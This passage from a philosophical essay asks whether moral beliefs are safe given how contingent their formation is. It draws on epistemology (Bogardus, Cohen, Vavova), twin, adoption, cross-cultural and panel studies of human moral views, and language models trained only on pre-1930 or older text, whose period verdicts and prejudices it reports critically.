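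To decide such cases, Bogardus recommends asking whether, in the situation as it stands, the believer would be right if she formed a belief in this way. He warns against judging this by how similar two possible worlds seem overall. A world with a nuclear war is very unlike ours, yet it seems plainly true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been one. He also warns against answering yes simply because the belief is true, since that would make every true belief safe.

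The bridge and the antidote show that the inference is invalid as it stands. But some past dangers do make a belief unsafe. Suppose a woman decides what to think about assisted dying by tossing a coin, and the coin happens to give her the right answer. The coin can't now land the other way, but her belief is still a lucky guess. The teenagers failed before you used the bridge, and the nurse acted before you used your faculties. But the woman formed her belief by tossing the coin, so luck was part of her method.

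An upbringing that gives a child better evidence or better judgment resembles the antidote. In a similar case from Bogardus, you are an elderly friend of Copernicus in 1515, and he confides his unpublished findings to you. In another town you would have trusted other experts, who would have told you that the Earth stands still. You were lucky to have such a friend, but given what he told you, it is no accident that you are right. Likewise, a child who grew up hearing former slaves describe their lives was lucky in her neighbours, and she had better evidence about slavery than a planter's child did. If a child is merely taught a verdict, and nothing made the right one more likely to be taught than the wrong one, her upbringing is much closer to the coin.

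### Learning where a belief came from

Even if a belief is safe, its holder may learn something about its history that ought to make her less confident. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths (those that hold because of what words mean) and synthetic ones, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

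Sher (2001) argues in *But I Could Be Wrong* that contingency and controversy together seriously challenge the authority of our moral judgments. He thinks the challenge to empirical beliefs is much weaker. He has few empirical beliefs that thoughtful people reject just because they weigh the evidence differently, and when a creationist disagrees with him, he can see why his own background is better. By that reasoning, we should worry more about how we came to our beliefs about assisted dying than about how we came to our beliefs about slavery, because thoughtful people still disagree about assisted dying.

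Roger White doubts that an irrelevant influence on a belief gives any reason for worry beyond the disagreement it reveals. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses White's variation on Cohen's story, in which Harvard has no graduate students but would have taught any it had to reject the analytic/synthetic distinction. White grants that Cohen should still be worried, but only because capable people disagree with him, even if some of those people are merely possible. Vavova replies that an influence can undermine a belief that nobody disputes, as it would if a dictator had brainwashed everyone. In her view, disagreement and irrelevant influence are two sources of evidence that one has made a mistake.

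An irrelevant influence on a belief is not always evidence of a mistake, and Vavova uses a thought experiment to show when it is. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that the video showed half the participants subliminal images that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that they don't know which half you were in. You can't reasonably conclude that you were in the unprimed half because pet therapy works and you believe it does. An experimenter might have been primed too, as anyone might, but she has no evidence that she was, whereas your probability of error is about one half.

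Vavova draws from this the principle that you should revise your confidence in something to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. The reason must be independent of both the belief in question and the arguments that led you to it. She rejects the stronger demand that you revise unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken, because nobody could have such a reason against the suggestion that they are a brain in a vat.

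Cohen accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction as a student at Oxford, while students at Harvard tended to reject it. He thought the two were equally good places to learn philosophy. Vavova says he should have been less confident in his view, because one of them was turning out graduates with a false view and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He might have been entitled to keep his view if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was a charismatic guru and Oxford's was a bore. That would have given him a reason to doubt the Harvard students' judgment without assuming they were wrong about the distinction.

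The principle gives different results for the test beliefs. Suppose a woman learns that she would have approved of slavery if planters had raised her. Planters lived off slave labour, so they had a motive to find it acceptable whether it was or not. This gives her a reason to distrust that upbringing, and the reason doesn't depend on her own verdict about slavery. Now suppose she learns that she would have opposed assisted dying if the equally thoughtful family next door had adopted her. She has no comparable reason to distrust the neighbours, so she ought to be less sure of her view.

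### Once the weights are fixed

Suppose a developer trains a model that condemns slavery, then finds that another random seed would have produced one that excuses it. Bogardus writes about people, but we can ask his question about the finished model: as things stand, will the answer it gives with these weights be true? If the model consistently condemns slavery however the question is worded, then it will be, and the other seed is a past danger, like the teenagers under the bridge.

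The dangers pass one at a time. The starting weights are set before the network sees any text. Once pretraining ends, the model may be out of danger from a different pretraining corpus but still exposed to different raters or principles, because the developer can still change these. After release, the remaining dangers are present ones, such as an oddly worded question or further fine-tuning. A person's dangers pass in roughly the same order, from conception through early childhood to school, but other people continue to influence her throughout adulthood.

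Before training starts, none of these dangers has passed. Even after training, we can't set them aside if we describe the model's method as the whole procedure of picking a seed, training on this text with these raters, and holding whatever verdict comes out. Then the choice of seed is a step in the method, as the toss was for the woman with the coin, and the belief is unsafe if another seed would have reversed it. Bogardus's cases show that an objector who relies on other seeds has to defend this coarse description of the method, but not that the description is wrong.

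Checking what else a model gets right with the same fixed weights can help answer this question. The nurse's antidote protected every faculty, so the person who received it gets many other things right. Once you are holding the faulty calculator that happens to show 156 for 12 × 13, you no longer risk drawing another, but it may still be wrong about 12 × 14. If a model is right about slavery and also about debt bondage, forced marriage and child labour, a lucky seed seems to have given it something like good judgment. If it gives the right verdict on assisted dying but erratic ones on switching off a ventilator or refusing food, the seed has probably done no more than the coin did. This test works better for slavery than for assisted dying, because someone has to judge the answers to related questions, and people who disagree about assisted dying will often disagree about those too.

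### Planning a run and reading an answer

A developer planning a training run wants to know whether the procedure could easily produce a model with false moral beliefs. Suppose one in ten seeds would produce a model that excuses slavery. Runs with other seeds are the nearest alternatives, so the developer should conclude that the procedure is unsafe and that any model it produces needs checking.

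A user reading an answer from one of the other ninety models, by contrast, wants to know whether that model could easily mislead her about slavery. If its condemnation is steady, it could not. The developer and the user can both be right because they hold different things fixed. So a critic who says the model could easily have excused slavery may not contradict a defender who says it could not easily go wrong.

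The same distinction applies to parents and their grown children. A couple expecting a baby might ask whether the upbringing they plan could easily produce an adult who thinks cruelty is acceptable. They don't yet know their daughter's temperament, friends or teachers, so they have to count each of these as a risk. At forty, the daughter can ask whether she could easily be wrong about cruelty, given the person she has become. Her teachers and childhood friends are now in the past and no longer count as risks. So we should compare the developer with the parents and the finished model with the grown daughter.

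The user still has to decide how much confidence to place in the answer. Suppose models trained from different seeds split evenly over assisted dying. Half of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct, and the seed gives no reason to trust one model over another. Someone who forms her view by trusting one of these models, and who knows about the split, is in the same position as the participant who has read the experimenters' email. It doesn't help her that the model now answers consistently, because the wrong models may be just as consistent.

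An uneven split is harder to interpret. If nine models in ten support assisted dying, a model picked at random has a one in ten chance of being wrong if assisted dying is permissible, and a nine in ten chance if it is not. The user can't tell from the split whether it is permissible. She needs independent reason to think that this kind of training tends towards the truth before she can treat the majority as a guide. Once she knows the split, she learns nothing more about assisted dying by finding out that her own model is in the majority.

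People rarely get evidence of this kind about themselves, because nobody can rerun their own childhood. Bogardus holds that people who are unaware of such facts, through no fault of their own, are not irrational to keep their beliefs. Most users of a chatbot are in this position if its developer has never run the count or has kept the result private. If the developer published an even split, a user who had relied on the model's verdict would have to lower her confidence, even though the model had not changed.

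## How far human moral views depend on parents, culture and era

Researchers study how much upbringing shapes moral views by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, adopted children with biological children, and people from different countries or generations. Not all of these comparisons bear on modal safety. A survey can show that Nigerians and Swedes disagree about homosexuality without showing that any particular Swede could easily have agreed with the Nigerians.

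### Parents and genes

Children tend to share their parents' outlook. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis et al., 2021) notes that researchers have confirmed this in more than 100 reports over 60 years. One of the larger family studies, from Virginia, is *Transmission of Attitudes Toward Abortion and Gay Rights* (Eaves and Hatemi, 2008), which analysed a 1986 postal questionnaire completed by 29,356 adult twins and their relatives. The form named each topic in a word or two, and people answered "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree", whichever came to mind first.

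Eaves and Hatemi measured how closely family members' views on abortion and gay rights correlate, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between parents and their adult children was between 0.37 and 0.50 on both topics. Husbands and wives were more alike, at 0.63 on abortion and 0.58 on gay rights. A mother's view of abortion therefore helps predict her daughter's, but many daughters disagree with their mothers.

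Parents pass on genes as well as opinions, so this resemblance doesn't show that upbringing matters. Comparing twins helps separate the two, because identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If families treat fraternal twins as similarly as they treat identical twins, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. In the Virginia sample, identical twins' views correlated at 0.55 to 0.68 and same-sex fraternal twins' views at 0.37 to 0.56. Doubling the gap, a traditional rough estimate of genetic influence, attributes 22% to 41% of the variation to genes, depending on the topic and the sex of the twins.

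Eaves and Hatemi's model attributes 50% to 70% of the variation in attitudes to genes. Part of the increase comes from correcting for inconsistency in people's answers, and part comes from accounting for how people choose spouses. If people choose spouses who share their attitudes, and those attitudes are partly genetic, fraternal twins inherit similar genes from both parents and share more than the usual half of the relevant genes. Comparing them with identical twins then understates the effect of genes. If couples instead agree because they grew up in the same churches or persuaded each other, the genetic share is lower than the model estimates.

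On the same model, what children learned from their parents' attitudes explains less than 5% of the variation among adults, and experiences that siblings did not share explain 20% to 30%. *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* reports that other twin studies also find a large genetic share, about 50% for attitudes to several political issues.

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly, because adopted children don't inherit their adoptive parents' genes. Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30 and had mostly left home long before. For most of the seven political attitudes they measured, both parents influenced their children through upbringing as well as genes. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing had its largest on political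 orientation and egalitarianism.

Twin and adoption studies disagree about political participation as well. The twin study *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* found that parental environments had virtually no effect on it. Adoption studies of voting and of standing for office, such as Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren's *It Runs in the Family* (2017), which followed Swedish adoptees, found that birth and upbringing mattered about equally. Political participation is not a moral view, but this disagreement is a reason not to treat the Virginia figure of under 5% as settled.

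Adoption studies come closest of these designs to showing how the same person could have turned out differently, since a child placed with one family could often have gone to another on the same waiting list. But adoption agencies screen families, so adoptive homes are more alike than homes in general, and these studies probably understate how much a very different family could have changed a child's moral views.

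Even a large genetic share would not make moral beliefs safe. If genes explain much of why Americans disagree about abortion, a woman's view depended heavily on which egg and sperm met, and her parents could easily have had a child who disagrees with her. This chance event is the closest human equivalent of a model's random seed. Identical twins who grew up together are the nearest thing to the same person growing up twice. Their views correlate at 0.55 to 0.68, so they still often disagree, though part of the difference is noise, because anyone's answer can change when they are asked the same question twice.

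The genetic share also describes differences within one population at one time. In 1986, 62% of the men and 51% of the women in the Virginia sample disagreed with "gay rights". In 2025, when pollsters asked Americans a different question, 39% called homosexuality morally wrong. Genes can't have changed much in four decades, so something else must have moved the average, even if genes still help explain who falls above or below it.

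### Culture

The recent American figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026). Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Its samples outside the United States were nationally representative and totalled 28,333 adults. The table gives the extremes for five of the behaviours.

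| Behaviour | Lowest share calling it unacceptable | Highest share calling it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | France, 53% | Indonesia and Turkey, 92% |
| Using contraceptives | Sweden, 1% | India, 48% |
| Getting a divorce | Sweden, 4% | India, 65% |
| Having an abortion | Sweden, 5% | Indonesia, 93% |
| Homosexuality | Germany and Sweden, 5% | Nigeria, 96% |

Countries differ far more over some behaviours than others. At least half of the adults in every country surveyed condemned affairs, while the share condemning abortion or homosexuality ranged from almost none to almost all. Some people who did not condemn a behaviour said that it was not a moral issue, rather than that it was acceptable. But someone who thinks homosexuality is not a moral issue still denies that it is wrong, so she and someone who condemns it can't both be right.

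Religion explains only part of this. Among Muslims, 93% in Indonesia and a third in Israel call abortion wrong. Among European Christians, the share ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain, while most Christians in the African and Latin American countries surveyed call it wrong. These figures give a Swedish Lutheran good reason to think that her view of abortion was shaped by Sweden as well as by her faith. But she can't infer from them how easily she could have thought otherwise, because a childhood in Nigeria was never a close possibility for her.

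People's answers to trolley problems, which ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, show both a common pattern and a cultural difference. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses through the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five. In Loop, the diverted trolley stops only because it hits the worker. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley.

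In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge, so the ordering is very hard to attribute to any one culture. Acceptance averaged 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge across countries, but the levels varied a good deal, especially within Asia. People accepted the sacrifice more often in countries where it is easy to leave old friends and find new ones (a correlation of 0.67 for Switch). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who can't easily replace their friends have more to lose by holding a view that makes them look untrustworthy.

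The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young men with a college education, so the levels for whole countries may be quite inaccurate. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of the sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so it is not limited to rich, urban countries.

National averages alone can't show that living in a country changes anyone's moral views, since countries also differ in wealth, religion and history. A better design is to study people of similar origin who grew up under different institutions, or people of different origins who live under the same ones.

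Germany provided such a case when it reunited in 1990. The Allies had divided the country for military and political reasons, without regard to what people on either side thought about justice. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared Germans' views on how far the state should provide for people in need. Years after reunification, East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. The two groups were converging, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

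This is better evidence of what could have happened to one person than an international survey is. A family near the new border in 1945 could easily have ended up living on the other side, which would probably have changed their views on the duties of the state. It is less clear how much it would have changed their views on killing or cruelty. The two systems disagreed specifically about government provision, so views on that were the kind that division was most likely to change.

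Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, found that immigrants' support for redistributing income rose with average support in the country they had left. This association was about as large as the one with household income, and it persisted strongly among immigrants' children. The children had grown up with the new country's institutions, so their families and communities must have passed on some of the old country's outlook. The parental effect in the Virginia twins was tiny, but a twin study that looks at differences between families in one society can easily miss an influence that a whole community shares. Parents, relatives and neighbours from one country tend to hold similar views.

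### Era

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) open *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* with this example because it raises the old puzzle of whether opinion changes because people change their minds or because those who held the old view die and younger people with different views take their place.

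To find out, they used panels run between 2006 and 2014, in which the same adults answered the same survey questions three times over four years. If someone has a settled view but sometimes gives a stray answer, her first and second answers predict her third equally well. If she has changed her mind, her second answer is the better predictor. For each of 183 items, Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much of the predictive weight belonged to the second answer. A value of 0.5 indicates settled views, and values near 1 indicate lasting changes. Most items were between 0.5 and 0.6.

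One item asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all of those changes were stray answers, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of having changed their minds for good. About 40% of items showed no evidence of lasting change, and no item showed it in more than 5% of the sample.

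In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 survey items from five countries, some tracked for more than a decade. On average, change during the study accounted for less than 10% of the stable differences between adults, and for views on abortion it accounted for essentially none.

Lersch reached a less static conclusion in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on longer-running panels and finds lasting change on most questions. The dispute is smaller than it looks, because the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, as Edelmann and colleagues point out. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

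Kiley and Vaisey's model can't detect a shift that moves everybody in the same direction, as a change of era might. And turnover can't explain every rapid change. In Kenya, the share of adults who called divorce wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Most Kenyan adults in 2025 had already been adults in 2013, so unless young Kenyans were almost unanimous, many older people must have changed their answers. Some supporters of a ban on interracial marriage must also have changed their minds, or at least stopped admitting to the old view, since someone who was 30 in 1972 was only 60 when the question was dropped.

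Moral opinion has moved in different directions in different countries. The share of Indians who called divorce wrong rose from 53% to 65% over the same twelve years, while the share of South Africans who condemned homosexuality fell from 62% to 49%, as MambaOnline reported in *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* (2026). Views also differ by age. Older people are usually stricter, but 85% of Canadians under 40 condemn affairs, compared with 73% of older Canadians.

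A person's moral views depend a lot on the years before about age 30. On whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting changes of view among younger adults and none among people over 30. A forty-year-old's view is therefore unlikely to change now, but it may owe a good deal to what people around her thought when she was twenty. In the terms used earlier, the danger from their influence has passed.

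She could also have turned twenty at a different time. Since 1947, Gallup has asked Americans whether the law should let doctors painlessly end the life of an incurable patient at the request of the patient and family. The share who said yes rose from 37% in 1947 to 71% in 2024. Being born fifty years earlier is a remote possibility, but a sibling born ten years earlier is a much closer alternative, and on some questions ten years is enough to change how likely someone is to hold a given view.

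### Slavery before opinion polls

No surveys recorded what ordinary people thought about slavery when it was legal, so the evidence comes from laws and from people who wrote. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. In the fourth century AD, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned owning human beings outright, but few people accepted his view for well over a thousand years.

The Quakers of Pennsylvania, a small community, took almost a century to reject slavery. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown signed a protest against slavery and sent it to their local meeting. It was passed up to the yearly meeting, which declined to act, and many Quakers went on owning slaves. During the eighteenth century John Woolman visited slaveholding Quakers in their homes and persuaded some of them to free their slaves. In 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting barred its members from owning slaves.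 Some Quakers had changed their minds by then, and others had died before the change was complete.

The era also affected how safe each person's belief about slavery was. In 1750, two Quakers in the same town could disagree about it, and a child raised in one household could easily have been raised in the other. An abolitionist of that time could therefore easily have been wrong about slavery. A child born in Philadelphia today would have to lead a very unusual life to end up defending it. If it is true now that slavery is wrong, it was true in 1750, but the belief was much less safe then because the people who held it could more easily have come to believe otherwise.

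### Near-universal norms

Anthropologists have also looked for moral views that all societies share. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour, namely helping kin, loyalty to the group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, fair division and respect for others' property. They checked ethnographic descriptions of 60 societies from six regions of the world. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, the descriptions almost always mentioned these behaviours and were uniformly positive about them. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used software to search descriptions of another 196 societies for moral vocabulary and again found most of the seven values in most societies.

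Given these results, a person raised by any other parents or in any other country would very probably still have valued helping relatives and returning favours. The results apply to individuals as well as populations, because if every society approves of a practice, so does every society a person might have grown up in.

But the method has weaknesses. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that the databases of coded ethnographies used in research on moralising gods have gaps and don't sample societies representatively. The same may be true here. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which is behind many moral rules about purity. And an ethnographer's record that a community admires fairness in general doesn't show how its members judge disputed cases.

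Cultures can agree on general values and still disagree deeply about how to apply them. Awad and colleagues note that every culture prohibits some form of homicide but that cultures disagree about which, for example over what counts as self-defence. The seven values also don't specify whom they protect, so someone who holds all of them may still be indifferent to what happens to outsiders. A slaveholding society could admire loyalty, deference and respect for property, and slaveholders defended slavery as a property right. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people judge a wrong less severely when it happened long ago or far away, or when a local authority approves of it.

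### The three test beliefs in order

Of the three test beliefs, the most stable is that it is wrong to be cruel to a child for fun. The evidence is indirect, since pollsters have little reason to ask about it. Societies have permitted much violence towards children, but usually with an excuse such as discipline, religion or war, which cruelty for fun lacks. Romans watched people die in the arena for entertainment, so people have not always objected to cruelty for enjoyment. But the victims were mostly adults whom the audience regarded as criminals, captives or slaves. If the belief has a weak point, it is probably that people may likewise not think every child matters.

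Someone growing up today would very probably still believe that slavery is wrong if they had a different mother, school or set of friends, and in most cases if they lived in a different country. The belief was far less secure for people born three centuries ago, but their circumstances are remote from ours. More recently, in 2014, Islamic State enslaved Yazidi women and children in Iraq and defended the practice in its magazine, and its recruits included people from countries that had banned slavery long before. So people today can still come to accept slavery, though few are ever close to doing so.

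The belief that a competent dying adult may be helped to die is the least stable by a clear margin. About three in ten US adults reject the practice as Gallup describes it, and in 1947 a majority did. Young adults are still forming their views on related questions. No twin study cited here asked about assisted dying, but if views on it resemble views on abortion, identical twins raised together will often disagree. Someone who supports assisted dying could therefore easily have come to oppose it, even living in the same town and decade.

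## How far model verdicts depend on the training text

The most drastic change of text available is to train a model only on what people had published by a given date, such as 1930. We can't change a person's upbringing in the same way. Telling a modern model to play a person from 1930 is not a substitute, because its training text covers later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove the later knowledge.

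Levine, Duvenaud and Radford present Talkie, the largest of the four projects discussed here, as a "vintage" model (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on older English text (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Kocur trained three small Polish models (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026), and Liu trained one model on Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

| Model | Text runs to | Parameters | Training text | Evidence about its moral outlook |
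|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | Verdicts on 12 contested questions |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 98% from Harvard Library's books | A warning that it may offend |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 3.1 billion words of Polish, mostly periodicals | Two elicited passages and 32 read by hand |
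| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 (target) | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters from 12,262 books | One sentence of warning |

### Keeping later text out

Filtering documents by library date can let later text into a period model's training data. Catalogues often date a journal or an official series by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter set at 1913. An early version of TypewriterLM expressed both a later fact and a later moral opinion when it stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation and "expanded freedom of choice". Luo and colleagues trace this statement to a congressional journal that began in 1789.

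Kocur searched the Polish documents for words that would reveal later text, such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", but had to drop "Stalin" because it was already a surname in the Polish press of 1914. Between 0.04% and 0.38% of the text is still known or suspected to date from after the cutoff. Liu's task was harder because the Chinese collections have no publication dates. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a thorough re-dating, Liu still found at least four whole books that may be too late, and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

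Builders also test the finished model for knowledge of events after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable various models found descriptions of historical events from 1700 to 2025. Improbability rose around the cutoff for the period models but stayed fairly flat for a modern model. They also asked each period model 1,744 questions about events, and none showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. These tests measure factual knowledge, and Luo and colleagues warn that later social values are harder to detect, because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them. A period model could know nothing about the Second World War and still have absorbed some of the morality that came after it.

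### Talkie's moral verdicts

Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain. About half chatted with Talkie and the rest with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI. Each participant then predicted how the model would complete four sentences about contested behaviour. Among those who had chatted with Talkie, the rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with a fall from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

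The verdicts the participants were trying to guess are more useful here than that result about the participants, because Yakura and colleagues had to collect them from both models in advance. They turned 12 questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey into unfinished sentences. A 1936 question, for example, became a sentence about a married woman who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for them both, and it stopped just before the verdict. The model supplied a one-word judgment and then a short reason. Yakura and colleagues drew 25 answers to each item and chose a reference answer, preferring the side the model took most often.

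The other items covered contraception, capital punishment, hitting a misbehaving child, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, gun permits and employing an openly homosexual teacher. The two models gave opposing verdicts on ten of the twelve items. Talkie's reference answers called the death penalty for murder justifiable and a marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

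Talkie and GPT-5.5 disagreed on ten of the twelve questions, which is a very high rate, but it doesn't measure how much moral verdicts in general depend on the era of the training text. Yakura and colleagues sought contested questions, and they drew four of the twelve from a list ranked by how far public opinion had moved. They say that performance on the set doesn't indicate performance on moral topics in general. They also restricted GPT-5.5 to two options, because in 94 of 300 trial answers it had commented on the question instead of answering it. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore be between a view that Talkie readily expressed and one that GPT-5.5 gave only because of this restriction.

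Talkie may not match the people of its own time either. Its usual answer agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items, and those polls were taken after its training cutoff. Its training text comes from people who could write and get published, and whose work libraries kept. Talkie is therefore better evidence of how training text affects a model than of how living in a different era affected people.

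Talkie gave opposite verdicts in different draws on euthanasia and on hitting a misbehaving child. By the working test for belief used earlier, it probably has no settled view of euthanasia that different training text could have reversed. When participants questioned it freely, they noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgments about particular groups that conflicted with that principle. People in slaveholding societies did the same, so this inconsistency may well come from the training text.

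None of the 12 items is about slavery or cruelty for fun. The closest is about hitting a child who has misbehaved, which gives the hitter an excuse.

### Period prejudice in Polish and Chinese

The evidence from the other three projects is thinner. Kocur gave two of the Polish models the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock phrase of the period press, and both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for office. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic report and contradicted itself within three lines, counting 700,000 foreign Jews in a province to which it gave 82,000 in all. These outputs show that the models can be prompted to write antisemitic text, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

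Kocur had the larger model continue 2,577 neutral openings. About 12% of the continuations (320) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced, which implies a rate of roughly one in a hundred across all the continuations. The estimate rests on only three cases, and Kocur notes that its uncertainty spans a factor of seven. Five modern language models that scored a similar set of passages disagreed with one another by almost as much.

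These Polish models only continue text. If a model continues an antisemitic column, that shows it can imitate such columns, and it may continue a rebuttal equally well. The models have no default character that answers questions, so I doubt that they have moral beliefs at all.

Liu says the Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, which are offensive today, but reports no measurements of the model's values. Luo and colleagues likewise warn that TypewriterLM may offend modern readers and reflects just one possible outlook from 1913.

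### Small models and modern teachers

Period models are less capable than modern assistants, partly because the amount of old writing that survives in digital form limits how large a model it can support. On a test of everyday common sense, Talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with roughly an eighth of its parameters. A weak model can give a strange verdict because it misreads the question. When Yakura and colleagues tried the phrase "for a woman to end a pregnancy", Talkie interpreted it as childbirth, and they had to add the word "deliberately".

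Modern wording can also put a period model, one trained on old text, at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of the common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A period model's moral answers might also shift with the style of the question.

According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, Talkie's developers also trained a twin on modern text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Disagreements between Talkie and this twin would be much easier to attribute to the training text than disagreements between Talkie and GPT-5.5. Yakura and colleagues suggest using the twin in future work.

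Post-training works against the whole purpose of a period model, because hardly anyone alive can write example answers with a 1930 outlook. Talkie's developers took their examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then adjusted the chat version to give answers that another language model, acting as judge, preferred. The aim was to make it follow instructions better, but a modern judge may also prefer answers that sound decent to modern ears. (An etiquette manual is hardly neutral either, as it would teach the model the most respectable morality of its day.)

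Luo and colleagues went further to avoid this. They accepted an example answer only if every word in it appeared in the old passage it came from, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Yet Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, and modern models helped choose which examples to keep. The vocabulary rule can't prevent selection by moral content. Victorian authors wrote both for and against votes for women in much the same words, so a judge that kept the arguments in favour would produce a more modern model without admitting any modern words.

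It is unclear how much this affected the 12 verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues refer in one place to the instruction-tuned Talkie but say in another that the historical model has no instruction tuning. If they did use the chat version, its training probably made its verdicts more like GPT-5.5's, and the base model might disagree with GPT-5.5 even more sharply. The reported disagreement therefore seems more likely to be too small than too large, though a small model could also disagree because it is confused.

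### A different sample of the same text

The period models show that changing the training text can change a model's verdicts, at least on contested questions. But they are remote alternatives to a present-day model, and the safety of that model's beliefs depends on what it would believe if trained on other text its developer might plausibly have used.

The nearest alternative to a model's actual training text is another sample of the same websites and books. Suppose a share p of the documents that discuss a question take one side, and a sample contains n such documents. If each were drawn independently, the share in the sample would typically differ from p by about the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With a million documents about slavery, 95% of them condemning it, the typical difference is about 0.02 percentage points, so a new sample would condemn slavery by almost the same majority. With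 only 100 documents on an obscure dilemma and a 55% majority, about one sample in seven would have a majority for the other side.

Real documents copy one another, so samples of them vary more than this, and a model does not simply count votes. But the arithmetic suggests that resampling is far more likely to change verdicts on rarely discussed questions than on famous ones. People have written so much about assisted dying that a fresh sample would probably have the same balance of argument. The risk is greater for related questions that are discussed less, such as whether a pharmacist may refuse to supply the drugs. On the wider reading of safety, errors on these questions also count against the main belief.

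### A different filter

Developers discard some of the text they collect, often with effects they never considered. Kocur's pipeline rejected scanned documents in which fewer than 3% of the words were common ones like "and" or "of", to check that the text was really Polish. A 5% threshold would have seemed just as reasonable, but it would have rejected 373 more files, including an encyclopedia that Kocur calls the densest available source on what a nineteenth-century Pole knew. Even more arbitrarily, the corpus lacks the best period newspapers because the Polish National Library's server refused requests for the text in the summer of 2026. The server has since begun to allow them.

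Liu's two Chinese corpora were both supposed to stop at 1840, but their different dating rules produced models that reflected different periods. Under the first rule, only about 1.5% of the text came from the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644, so the model was trained on almost nothing from the two centuries before its cutoff. That corpus also included some twentieth-century authors.

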